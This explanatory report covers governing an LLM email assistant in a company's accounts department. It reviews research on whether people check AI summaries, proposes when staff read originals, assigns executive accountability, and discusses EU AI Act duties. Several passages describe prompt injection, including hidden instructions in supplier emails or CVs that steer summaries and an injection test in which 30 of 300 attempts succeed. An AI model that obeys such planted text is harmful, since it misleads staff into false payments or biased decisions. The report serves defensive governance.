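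The research organisation Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of question and differences between people, but they could not show that the summaries caused it. Most searches also matter much less than a payment, and someone looking up the height of a mountain has little reason to check the source.

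People check sources somewhat more when their task is to judge accuracy, but not much more. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references drew the most attention, the students clicked on only about 12% of the references and hovered the mouse over 22%. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the students rarely opened the references even though their only job was to assess accuracy.

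Office workers with Copilot also open fewer emails. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024, after each firm had given Copilot to a random half of its participants. Those who used it regularly spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email and opened about 21 fewer emails, from an average of 157.5. They replied to roughly as many threads as before. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, but the random assignment makes this good evidence that Copilot saves time. It is also evidence that some people stop opening originals. The study did not look at the content of any email or examine whether workers missed anything important.

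#### Reading the original helps, but not enough

The most useful experiment for a department writing a rule is in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In it, 162 people each judged 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Each person had one kind of help: the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or another AI model's explanation of the answer.

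| What people could consult | Average time per correct judgement | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | About 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | About 60% |

The last column is an estimate from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy. It suggests that an AI explanation more than doubled the share of errors that people accepted. Asking Copilot whether its own summary is correct is therefore probably a poor check. However, the researchers in this experiment told the model to justify the answer, and a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

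Showing people the relevant paragraphs worked well for the time it took. They rejected more correct answers than people who saw the full article, about 16% compared with 9%, but in an accounts department that mistake only leads to a phone call. Copilot's numbered citations could help in a similar way if staff opened them. For longer answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, so a citation is a better check on an account number than on the terms of a contract.

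Even the people with the full article accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers, and the study had excluded anyone who never opened it. However, the participants were members of the public earning $12 an hour, and they had little reason to care about the article's subject, threatened birds.

Motivation may make a large difference to how much people over-rely on a computer's answer, a tendency called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of this bias. Nine found it and four did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three of the nine had also done this, and they found much weaker bias. An experienced accounts employee who will have to explain a missing payment should do better than someone online without that experience or responsibility.

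Employees' expertise is the best argument for leaving the decision to them, and it deserves some weight. But expertise helps people judge what they read, and they must first decide whether to read the original at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Both may well be true of an employee who has already read many summaries that day. The decision also depends heavily on how often summaries contain planted text, which even an expert can't estimate from one inbox.

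### A rule for when to read

The department can treat the choice as a comparison between the time a summary saves and the expected loss from relying on it. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance of happening. Staff should read the original when

chance that the message is manipulated × extra chance of acting on it × size of the loss > value of the time saved.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each summary saves two minutes for an employee who costs the firm $30 an hour, a saving of $1. Twenty summaries a day would then save a little over three hours a week, close to what Dillon and colleagues measured for all uses of Copilot in email. Suppose also that relying on the summary raises the chance that a reader acts on a manipulated message by 20 percentage points, and that acting on one costs the firm $100,000.

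| Kind of message | Chance of manipulation | Expected loss from relying | Time saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 1 in 100,000 | $0.20 | $1 | Rely on the summary |
| Payment request | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $1 | Read the original |

The two choices are equally good when one message in 20,000 is manipulated. Above that rate, staff should read.

Nobody has measured the 20-point figure for email, but the answers in the table hardly depend on it. If it were only 2 points, relying on a summary of a payment request would still add $2 of expected loss to save $1. For ordinary email, even if relying on the summary made a mistake certain, the expected loss would be no more than the $1 saved. A loss of $100,000 is also far too high for most ordinary email, so the case for relying on those summaries is stronger than the table shows.

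The result depends much more on the chance of manipulation, and little is known about that. Steve Wilson, who leads OWASP's work on generative AI security, told ReversingLabs that there were signs of attackers experimenting, but he had not seen prompt injection become a routine, large-scale email attack. An estimate of one manipulated payment request in 1,000 could be much too high.

#### Why the rule should be narrow

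A department can deal with this uncertainty by requiring staff to read the original for fewer messages. Suppose the example firm receives only one manipulated message every fifty days, always about a change of bank details. If reading the original removes the extra 20 percentage points of risk, it avoids an expected loss of $20,000 every fifty days, or $400 a day. The cost depends on how many other messages staff also have to read in the original.

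| What staff must read in full | Messages a day | Cost of reading per day | Expected loss avoided per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every email they summarise | 40,000 | $40,000 | $400 |
| Everything about payments | 800 | $800 | $400 |
| Requests to change bank details | 10 | $10 | $400 |

A rule covering all email would cost a hundred times what it saved, and staff would ignore it. A rule covering all payment emails would still cost twice what it saved. The narrow rule would be worth having even if attacks were forty times rarer, but it protects only against the attack the department thought of, so somebody has to review it when attackers change tactics.

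The rule should also depend on what the employee is about to do rather than the kind of email they received. Employees know when they are about to type a new account number into the payment system, but if they have seen only the summary, they can't reliably tell what kind of email it is, because hidden text in the email could have kept the important part out of the summary.

For the accounts department, the rule might look like this:

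- Before changing a supplier's bank details, open the original email and ring the supplier on the number already in the firm's records.
- Before accepting a contract, or doing anything else that the firm can't easily reverse, read the original in full.
- If a summary contains a security alert, don't use its link or phone number. Report it to the security team.
- For newsletters, meeting notes and catching up on long threads, use the summary.

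The phone call is necessary because reading the original email doesn't stop ordinary fraud. If a criminal writes false bank details in plain view, the email and the summary will both show them. The call also protects against mistakes the model makes on its own, and against a tired reader seeing what they expect to see in the email.

The department head can estimate what a wrong payment would cost, but needs the security team to estimate how often someone tries to cause one. The team can start with the flagged emails in the audit log and the suspicious summaries that staff report, and ask the vendor what it sees at other customers. These figures will be rough, but for changes of bank details the team only needs to show that the chance of a request being an attack is above one in 20,000. At ten such requests a day, one attack every few years would exceed that.

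Employees still have to use their judgement, because no rule will cover cases like a supplier who suddenly writes in a different tone. They should be able to open any original without having to justify the time. For the few actions on the list, the firm can rely less on staff remembering and cooperating. For example, an administrator could set up the payment system to reject a new account number unless the employee attaches the original email and enters the name of the person they rang.

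## Which office inside the company should be accountable?

No single office is well placed to answer for all three jobs. At the example firm, the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems, should answer for the content checks, and the chief information security officer (CISO) for reviewing the logs. The finance director should answer for the accounts department's rule on reading originals, and for whether the department uses the assistant at all. Other companies divide the work differently, and nobody has shown that one arrangement prevents more harm than another.

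### Six candidates

The CISO is the strongest candidate to be accountable for anything that looks like an attack. If a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to the LLM, the CISO's staff already know how to search for other copies, handle phishing reports and reach the vendor at night. In a survey commissioned by Google, the Cloud Security Alliance found that security teams led AI protection at 53% of organisations. The CISO also gains little when an LLM helps the accounts department work faster, so has less reason than most executives to play down a risk.

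But a CISO can't easily judge whether an hour saved in accounts is worth a small chance of a false payment. Gartner's *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs* advises CISOs to influence AI governance without leading it or taking sole responsibility for it. AI governance covers much more than security, though, and Gartner expects the CISO to lead the cybersecurity part. That part clearly includes reading flagged summaries.

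The CIO's advantage is that their staff manage the permissions, sensitivity labels, licences and DLP rules that determine what the assistant can read. If a test shows that the accounts department can open the payroll folder, they can remove that access the same day, whereas the CISO may have to ask them to do it.

The problem with making the CIO accountable is that the CIO has often chosen the product. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the audit and certification company Schellman, argues that executives who assess their own purchases have an incentive to see them as low-risk, and calls the arrangement "a single point of failure". Schellman would keep one executive accountable but have security, legal and other departments contribute to the decision. Their input helps only if the CIO can't quietly ignore it.

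A dedicated AI risk executive would avoid this conflict. In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan, global head of cyber intelligence at the consulting firm Accenture, argues that one executive should examine the risk of new AI systems daily and discuss it regularly with the board, in the same conversation as the plans for using them. He says most companies discuss security later. The executive doesn't have to be the CISO, but the company must formally assign the role, and the board and other executives must back it.

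Whelan admits that this person may find the job a struggle, because it involves asking colleagues to slow down. He suggests drawing on leaders who already deal with risk, such as the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or a chief risk officer. For a firm with 2,000 staff and one purchased AI assistant, that is probably better than creating a new post.

A chief AI officer may have a stronger conflict of interest than the CIO because, according to BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), companies typically create the post to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. The post may also lack power. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* reports that about 48% of respondents had a chief AI officer, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments.

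The business owner is the manager whose department uses the feature and benefits from it. For the accounts department, this is the finance director, whose department loses the money if a false payment goes out and who can tell staff to stop using the assistant immediately. Deloitte recommends naming a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI. It warns against letting the CISO become the default owner of the business outcome.

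The finance director sees the hours saved every week, but a successful attack may come only once in several years. After four years without one, the director could easily conclude that the risk was never real. The director can't see how many hostile emails the filter caught unless the security team reports it.

A committee can bring together people who each know part of the problem. Lawyers know what the logs could reveal in a lawsuit, and personnel staff know how employees will react if someone can read their prompts. Technology leaders may not think to ask them. Only 11% of those in Deloitte's survey called legal, compliance and risk critical to achieving their objectives. In a survey by the research company Foundry, cited by BSI, 83% of organisations had an AI steering committee or task force, or intended to set one up.

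But Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a committee may meet without any record of it changing a deployment decision. Bansal (2026), in *AI Governance Programs*, suggests asking whether a governance programme has ever changed a decision, cancelled a feature, forced developers to retrain a model or made someone wait. The example firm could check a year of its committee's minutes for such cases. Even a good committee can't suspend the assistant at nine on a Friday evening, so it should advise while a named executive decides.

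### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often combine these offices through the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. The first line is the managers who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and security, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board independently of management.

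Suppose the finance director wants the assistant in the accounts department. The security team sends 300 test emails with planted instructions, 30 succeed, and the CISO objects. The finance director can then drop the plan, keep the assistant away from payment requests, or take the disagreement to the chief executive, but can't ignore the objection. Six months later, an internal auditor picks twenty changes of bank details and looks for the original email and a record of the phone call for each. The auditor also picks twenty urgent alerts and checks whether an analyst opened them.

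The model is useful here mainly because it separates owning a risk from being the expert on it. Without that separation, the finance director and the CISO can each hold the other responsible for the assistant, since finance wanted it and security approved it.

Security work falls in both the first and second lines, though. The CISO's staff do second-line work when they challenge the finance director's plan, but reading alerts every morning is first-line work because it means running a control, and they can't independently check how well they do it. A large company can give these tasks to separate teams. The example firm probably has too few security staff for that, so its auditor should check the alert reviews more often than most other things.

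The CIO's staff are in the first line because they run the system. If the CISO reports to the CIO, the person who challenges the settings works for the person who chose them. A CISO in that position needs a written right to take objections straight to the chief executive.

### Accountability without authority

The main objection to naming an owner is that the owner will mostly serve as someone to blame. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports the concern that companies could blame CISOs for AI incidents they can't prevent. In a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, described in Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Insider incidents include those caused by careless and dishonest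 employees as well as by AI, so these figures don't measure worry about LLM features alone.

Marshall Erwin, CISO of Fastly, which sells web delivery and security services, makes the objection more precise in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (2026). In Fastly's survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach. But IT operations staff helped manage incidents at 69% of organisations and security staff at 64%, and engineers may handle some attacks without either. Ownership was clear to 43% of respondents and unclear to another 43%.

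Almost all the organisations (94%) were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some gave CISOs clearer roles or more support, while others concentrated on legal protection and disclosure. Erwin accepts that legal protection has a place but points out that it doesn't patch systems or pay for repairs. He wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk and, if it put off acting, who accepted that risk. These are the right questions, although Erwin has a personal interest in the answers.

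#### The SolarWinds case

The best-known US attempt to hold a CISO personally liable ended without a judgment against him. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. Hackers had earlier used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' systems. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website continue. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again.

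The outcome should reassure CISOs a little, because it created no rule making them liable for a breach. But two years as a defendant is a heavy burden even for someone who doesn't lose, and the SEC said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

The claim that survived longest concerned the company's public statements. A CISO at the example firm would run a similar risk by signing a customer's questionnaire that says the assistant blocks all prompt injection, while holding test results showing that 30 of 300 injection attempts succeeded. Nobody can guarantee that every attempt will be blocked, so an honest answer about the remaining risk protects the CISO better.

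#### Matching the job to the power

The scapegoat objection is a good argument against assigning vague responsibilities. If the example firm made its CISO accountable for "AI security", the CISO would answer for a payroll folder that the IT department left open and an accounts employee who skipped a phone call. The CISO can reasonably answer for a specific task, such as reviewing urgent alerts within a day, if there are enough analysts to do it.

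Anyone who refuses a security request should also become accountable for the risk it would have reduced. If the CISO asks for licences to protect the shared invoice mailbox and the finance director turns down the cost, the finance director should answer for that risk and sign a short note saying so. This could tempt a CISO to request everything just to shift accountability, so each request should state its cost and the attack it would stop.

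Deciding who can stop the feature needs particular care. ISACA found that 56% of the professionals it polled did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour or less. Deloitte recommends writing down in advance who can approve a system and who can pause or restrict it.

At the earlier figure of $1 saved per summary, suspending the assistant for a day would cost $40,000 across the whole example firm, or $800 for 40 accounts employees. The CISO should therefore be able to suspend it for one department without asking anyone, because an unnecessary day's pause there costs far less than a $100,000 payment to a criminal. A suspension across the firm could require a call to the chief executive.

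### What companies do now

Questions about ownership differed across surveys in 2025 and 2026. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) covers a survey by the recruiter Artico Search and IANS, which sells security research and advice. Schellman (2026) published its own survey in July, and *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports one by the consultancy Pearl Meyer.

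| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question covered | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, security and privacy | Ultimate responsibility for harm from AI | Board or executives 28%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, CISO 13%, don't know 20% | Training and professional certificates |
| IANS and Artico | 514 CISOs | Primary accountability for AI governance | No single executive at 15% to 19%, depending on company size | Security advice and executive recruitment |
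| Schellman | 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 staff and $100 million in revenue | Who is ultimately accountable when AI risks emerge | CIO or head of IT 37% | AI governance audits and certification |
| BSI | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries, in 2025 | Whether the company has an AI governance programme | Yes, 24% | Training and other services for AI management standards |
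| Trellix | 600 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 staff | Change in their accountability for insider incidents | Grew for 92% | Security software |
| Fastly | Organisations worldwide | Ultimate accountability for a breach | CISO 73% | Web delivery and security |
| Pearl Meyer | 116 directors, executives and senior managers | Whether it is consistently clear who decides on AI | Yes for 34% of executives just below the CEO, 53% of directors and 57% of senior managers | Advice on executive pay and leadership |

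Every sponsor has something to sell to companies worried about AI. Schellman and BSI have the most direct interest because they sell AI governance services. ISACA sells qualifications in auditing AI governance. These interests may influence which questions the sponsors ask and which answers they put in headlines, though they don't make the figures wrong.

Differences in the questions asked explain much of the disagreement between surveys. Fastly asked who is accountable for breaches, and 73% of organisations named the CISO. ISACA asked about harm from AI, and 13% did. A false payment after a manipulated summary could count as either, so two people at the example firm could both answer honestly and name different executives. This is a good reason to assign specific tasks instead of "AI governance".

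Ownership also varied with company size in the IANS survey. The CISO most often owned AI governance at companies with under $1 billion in revenue (26%), and the CIO did at companies between $1 billion and $10 billion (38%). Above $10 billion, the most common owner was a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), followed by the CIO (18%), with the CISO at 7%. But only 73 CISOs from these largest companies answered, so the gap between the AI chief and the CIO is about three respondents.

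The same survey found that 65% of the largest companies had a head of AI security, though only 18% had made it a separate job. Among companies below $1 billion, 6% had made it a separate job and 38% combined it with another leadership job. The example firm would be following common practice if it added the duty to an existing manager's work.

Pearl Meyer's results are most interesting for a firm that thinks it has settled who is accountable, because the executives closest to the decisions were the least sure who made them. The survey split 116 people among several groups, so the exact percentages could easily be some way off. Fortune (2026) reported that in an earlier Pearl Meyer survey, 45% of directors but only 22% of executives ranked clear ownership among the top three factors in AI readiness. A chief executive can check for the same uncertainty in five minutes by asking the CIO, the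 CISO and the finance director separately who can suspend the assistant.

#### The claim that 54% can't name an owner

Sachin Bansal, Schellman's chief operating officer, writes that 54% of organisations can't say who owns AI governance. The Cloud Security Alliance republished his article on 31 August 2026. Several of the article's other figures match Schellman's survey, but he doesn't name a survey for the 54% figure.

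Schellman reports two other figures of 54% from the survey, both for organisations that have governance practices in place. In the July announcement, 54% regularly reported on AI governance to their board or executive leadership. In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 54% of organisations testing or using AI agents had assigned clear roles and accountability for the agents' decisions. Schellman's August article on the accountability gap even says that organisations can, in most cases, easily name an owner for AI decisions.

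The 54% claim also fits badly with the 37% who held the CIO or head of IT accountable. If both figures measured the same thing, only 9% of organisations would be left for every other kind of owner. Someone may have mistakenly reversed one of the positive figures, or Bansal may have had another source. Companies shouldn't rely on the 54% figure without seeing the survey question. The IANS figure of 15% to 19% is a better estimate of how many companies have no single accountable executive, though it includes only companies with a CISO.

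### Firms without a CISO

Many companies don't have a chief information security officer (CISO). Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% of their organisations had the role, up from 31% in 2023. These organisations all had revenue of at least $1 billion, so the share among smaller companies is probably lower.

If half of the companies under $1 billion had a CISO, and the CISO owned AI governance at 26% of those, as in the IANS results, the CISO would own it at only 13% of all companies that size. Companies without a CISO can't follow advice to give the CISO ownership.

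A company without a security executive may still have someone who does the work, such as a security manager in the IT department. The simplest arrangement is to make the head of IT accountable for both the content checks and the log reviews. But the head of IT would then be looking for evidence that their own settings had failed, and could be slow to find it.

A better arrangement is for the head of IT to keep the content checks while an executive who runs neither IT nor accounts, such as the operations director or general counsel, answers for the reviews. An outside security company can read the alerts, so the executive doesn't need to understand them, but does need to know how many arrived, how many the security company opened and what it found. The security company is responsible for reading the alerts, but the executive remains accountable for choosing the firm and acting on its reports.

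A small firm can manage the work. The example firm, whose figures are invented, had about eleven urgent alerts a day from 40,000 summaries. A firm with 200 staff and the same habits would have about one a day. At that size, the owner or managing director could reasonably be accountable for everything, as long as someone else occasionally checks a sample.

### Does naming an owner reduce harm?

The choice of office probably matters in some cases, but the direct evidence is very thin. BSI compared chief AI officers, expanded executive roles, governance councils and ownership by business units, and reports little evidence that any of them consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures. That is fairly candid for a company that sells governance services, but the conclusion also suits BSI because it promotes a standard that companies can adapt to any structure.

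The research literature has the same gap. Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and March 2026 and selected 122 studies from 4,512 records. They found that studies often call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information, and with what authority to overrule the system. A company that followed such advice would appoint a reviewer without knowing what the reviewer should do.

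Few of the 122 studies in the review tested whether oversight catches harmful outputs or whether responding to an incident leads to lasting change, and only 28 were empirical case studies. Researchers mostly studied oversight in simulations and rarely measured how often reviewers in real workplaces overrule a system. The review excluded company reports and blog posts, so it may have missed useful experience inside companies, but that experience is hard for outsiders to check.

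For its *State of AI trust in 2026*, McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations and scored how well developed their responsible AI practices were. Those with clear ownership averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. But governance is one of the score's five components, so naming an owner may raise the score directly, even if nothing else at the company changes. The clear-ownership group also included organisations that had given ownership to internal audit, which under the three lines model would leave the auditors checking their own work.

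It would be more useful to compare incidents at organisations with and without an owner. About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident, but McKinsey doesn't make that comparison. Even if it did, the results could mislead, because a company will find more attacks if someone reads its logs. A good owner might therefore increase the number of reported incidents for the first year.

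#### Why faster adoption is not evidence

Schellman found that 78% of organisations with mature AI governance had AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those with developing programmes. Bansal expresses this as a ratio of about 3.5 and calls governance an "accelerant" for AI. In a later article, Schellman suggests more cautiously that strong governance may be a sign of a better-equipped organisation.

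The link could run the other way. A company with agents in production has a pressing reason to write policies for them, while a company with none can wait. Money and technical staff could also explain both the agents and the policies, since a company with plenty of each can build agents and hire people to govern them.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 80 of 100 well-funded companies have mature governance, compared with 20 of 100 poorly funded ones. Suppose also that 90% of the well-funded companies and 10% of the poorly funded ones use agents, regardless of their governance.

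- Mature governance: (80 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.1) = 74 of 100 companies use agents
- Developing governance: (20 × 0.9) + (80 × 0.1) = 26 of 100 companies use agents

Governance has no effect in this example, yet the gap is nearly as wide as Schellman's. The same caution applies to the Cloud Security Alliance's headline that governance maturity is the strongest "predictor" of readiness for AI, because one thing can predict another without causing it.

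Schellman's respondents also rated their own organisations, and people who are proud of their AI projects may overrate the governance too. Faster adoption doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because a firm that puts the assistant in every department within a week could give attackers more summaries to manipulate.

Fastly's figures have a similar problem in the opposite direction. Half of the organisations it calls AI-first lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of the others. The AI-first organisations took 6.8 months to recover from incidents, against 3.9 months for the others, and their incidents cost 135% more. Erwin takes this as a sign that governance matters. But 44% of the AI-first organisations said attackers had directly exploited AI in their latest incident, against 6% of the others. AI-first organisations have more AI to attack and perhaps more complicated systems to repair,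 so unclear accountability may explain only part of the difference in recovery time and cost, or none of it.

#### What the known failures suggest

As a low-effort first step, Chaturvedi and colleagues propose taking documented failures and asking which control would have caught each one. They warn that this can't prove what would have happened, but it helps show where an owner could make a difference.

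A customer's AI security owner could have limited the damage from EchoLeak by removing unneeded permissions, but could not have repaired the flaw itself. They could also have found the Sent Items fault by having someone test every folder, and prevented a false payment by making sure staff rang the supplier.

In these cases the benefit comes from a specific action, and the owner makes sure that someone takes it. To test whether its chart helps, the firm could stage a manipulated invoice email and time how long staff take to report it and suspend the assistant. It could then fill in the chart and repeat the exercise with a different email three months later. Some improvement would come from practice, so one faster result wouldn't prove that the chart helped. If the second attempt was no faster, the firm would know that naming people in the chart had achieved little by itself.

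The main argument for naming owners is therefore that it adds little work. The firm can fill in a chart in a few meetings, and it would have to do most of the tasks anyway.

### A completed chart for the example firm

The chart below shows one defensible way to allocate the tasks. Each task goes to an executive with the power to carry it out and, where possible, someone else checks the work. The vendor's duties are in a single row because the firm can't perform them.

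A firm could reasonably make some of these choices differently. The general counsel decides how long to keep the logs because security staff will usually want to keep everything, despite the legal risk. A firm that is attacked often might give that decision to the CISO instead. The CIO accepts the remaining risk for ordinary email across the firm, but the finance director accepts it for payments because any loss would come out of the finance budget. The CISO can suspend the assistant in the accounts department, and the finance director decides when to restore it after hearing from the CISO. If they disagree, the chief executive decides.

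A firm without a CISO can give the CISO's rows in the chart to the operations director and have an outside security company do the reading and testing. The chart should name a person for each office and a deputy to cover holidays.

**One defensible allocation: the email assistant in the accounts department**

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner for every task and settle disputes | Chief executive's office | Chief executive | CIO, CISO, finance director, general counsel | Board |
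| Run the vendor's filter and repair it | Vendor's engineers | Vendor | CISO | CIO |
| Set permissions, labels and the rule on outside email | IT staff | CIO | CISO, department heads | Staff with the assistant |
| Test the filter, the settings and the log | Security staff | CISO | Vendor, IT staff | CIO, finance director |
| Approve the assistant for accounts and accept the remaining payment risk | Accounts manager prepares the case | Finance director | CIO, CISO, general counsel | Chief executive |
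| Review urgent alerts and reports from staff | Security analysts | CISO | Vendor's support team | Finance director, other recipients of the email |
| Decide how long to keep logs and who may open the text | Legal staff write the policy; IT staff apply it | General counsel | CISO, personnel department | All staff |
| Decide when staff must read the original | Accounts manager writes the rule; staff follow it | Finance director | CISO, general counsel | Accounts staff |
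| Suspend the assistant in accounts after a suspected attack | IT administrator on call | CISO | Security analyst on the case | Finance director, CIO, accounts staff |
| Restore the assistant in accounts | IT staff | Finance director | CISO, CIO, vendor | Accounts staff |
| Decide whether to notify a regulator or the people affected | Legal staff | General counsel | CISO, finance director | Chief executive, board |
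| Check a sample of decisions, alerts and payments | Internal auditor | Head of internal audit | Staff whose work the auditor samples | Board, chief executive |

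## What do law, standards and contracts make the deploying company answer for?

The deploying company answers to regulators for the personal data its LLM feature handles, and to customers for what the feature tells them. In some industries its board also answers for cybersecurity. Most of these duties come from laws that don't mention LLMs. The EU's AI Act adds few duties for an ordinary email assistant, and the vendor's contract usually leaves the deploying company to bear any losses from a bad summary.

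### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

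If the example firm has its offices in the EU, Microsoft is the provider of Copilot under the Act and the firm is a deployer. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of general-purpose models, which have separate rules. If the firm's IT staff build a contract search tool for internal use, the firm probably becomes the tool's provider as well as its deployer. A company outside the EU can also come under the Act if people in the EU use the output of its AI system.

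### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 contains the main duties of deployers, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Recruitment software is one example. If the firm's personnel department bought a tool that sorts job applications, the firm would have to do the following, according to the full text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page:

1. Use the tool according to the provider's instructions.
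2. Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
3. Make sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the firm controls it.
4. Monitor the tool. If it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it.
5. Report any serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
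6. Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the firm controls them.
7. Tell staff and their representatives before using the tool at work, and tell applicants that the firm uses it in decisions about them.

The second duty requires authority, so a junior recruiter who has to approve whatever the tool recommends would not satisfy it. The fourth duty also means that somebody must be able to suspend the tool, and many organisations haven't decided who.

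Article 26 does little to protect against hostile text. A CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve the applicant may still count as relevant and representative data. Protecting against such attacks is mainly the provider's job. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the requirements for high-risk systems address.

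A firm that relied on its vendor's default settings could break the rule that logs be kept for six months. Microsoft's standard audit log and Google's Gemini log both keep entries for 180 days. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so a high-risk tool with the same default would lose its entries up to four days too early. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs but does not separately require it to read them, although it would be hard to monitor the tool without reading them.

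Deployers remain free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A firm can therefore assign these duties to its CIO, CISO or head of personnel, as long as the people who do the work have the necessary skills and authority.

#### The start date

None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

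Articles written before July 2026 often give the original date for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that date still matters mainly because the Act's transparency rules began to apply then.

If a recruitment tool is already on the market before December 2027, the Act will cover the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption could be short for LLM products because vendors often replace the underlying models, but it is unclear whether a new model alone counts as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

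### Why an email summariser usually falls outside Article 26

The high-risk class depends on what the provider intends a system to be used for, not on how much money a mistake could cost. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways into the class. One is for safety components and products under EU product safety law. The other is a list of uses in eight areas:

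- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, and it doesn't include paying suppliers or summarising email. Even a system that rates the creditworthiness of companies isn't covered, because the entry on credit applies only to natural persons. The accounts assistant could therefore contribute to a $100,000 payment to a criminal without being classed as high-risk, although a tool that sorts applications for a summer job probably would be.

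Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a listed use out of the class. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories, or prepares for an assessment without influencing it. The Commission's draft makes it difficult for the provider of a CV summariser to claim this exemption. A system that labels material "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify as narrow, and leaving something out of a summary involves a similar judgement. Profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics, such as their likely performance at work, is never exempt.

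#### Assistants sold for everything

Copilot and Gemini are harder to classify than a simple summariser because their vendors sell them for many kinds of work. Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the whole system would be high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the vendor's advertisements showed a manager comparing candidates.

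On a literal reading, a firm that used such an assistant only for newsletters would still be deploying a high-risk system. That seems excessive, and it blurs the Act's own distinction between a system's intended purpose and misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. But the Commission has a reason for the rule, because otherwise a vendor could avoid every duty by selling a product for "productivity" and letting customers find the recruitment uses themselves.

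The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Until then, a narrow email summariser is fairly safely outside Article 26, but a general assistant's position is less certain.

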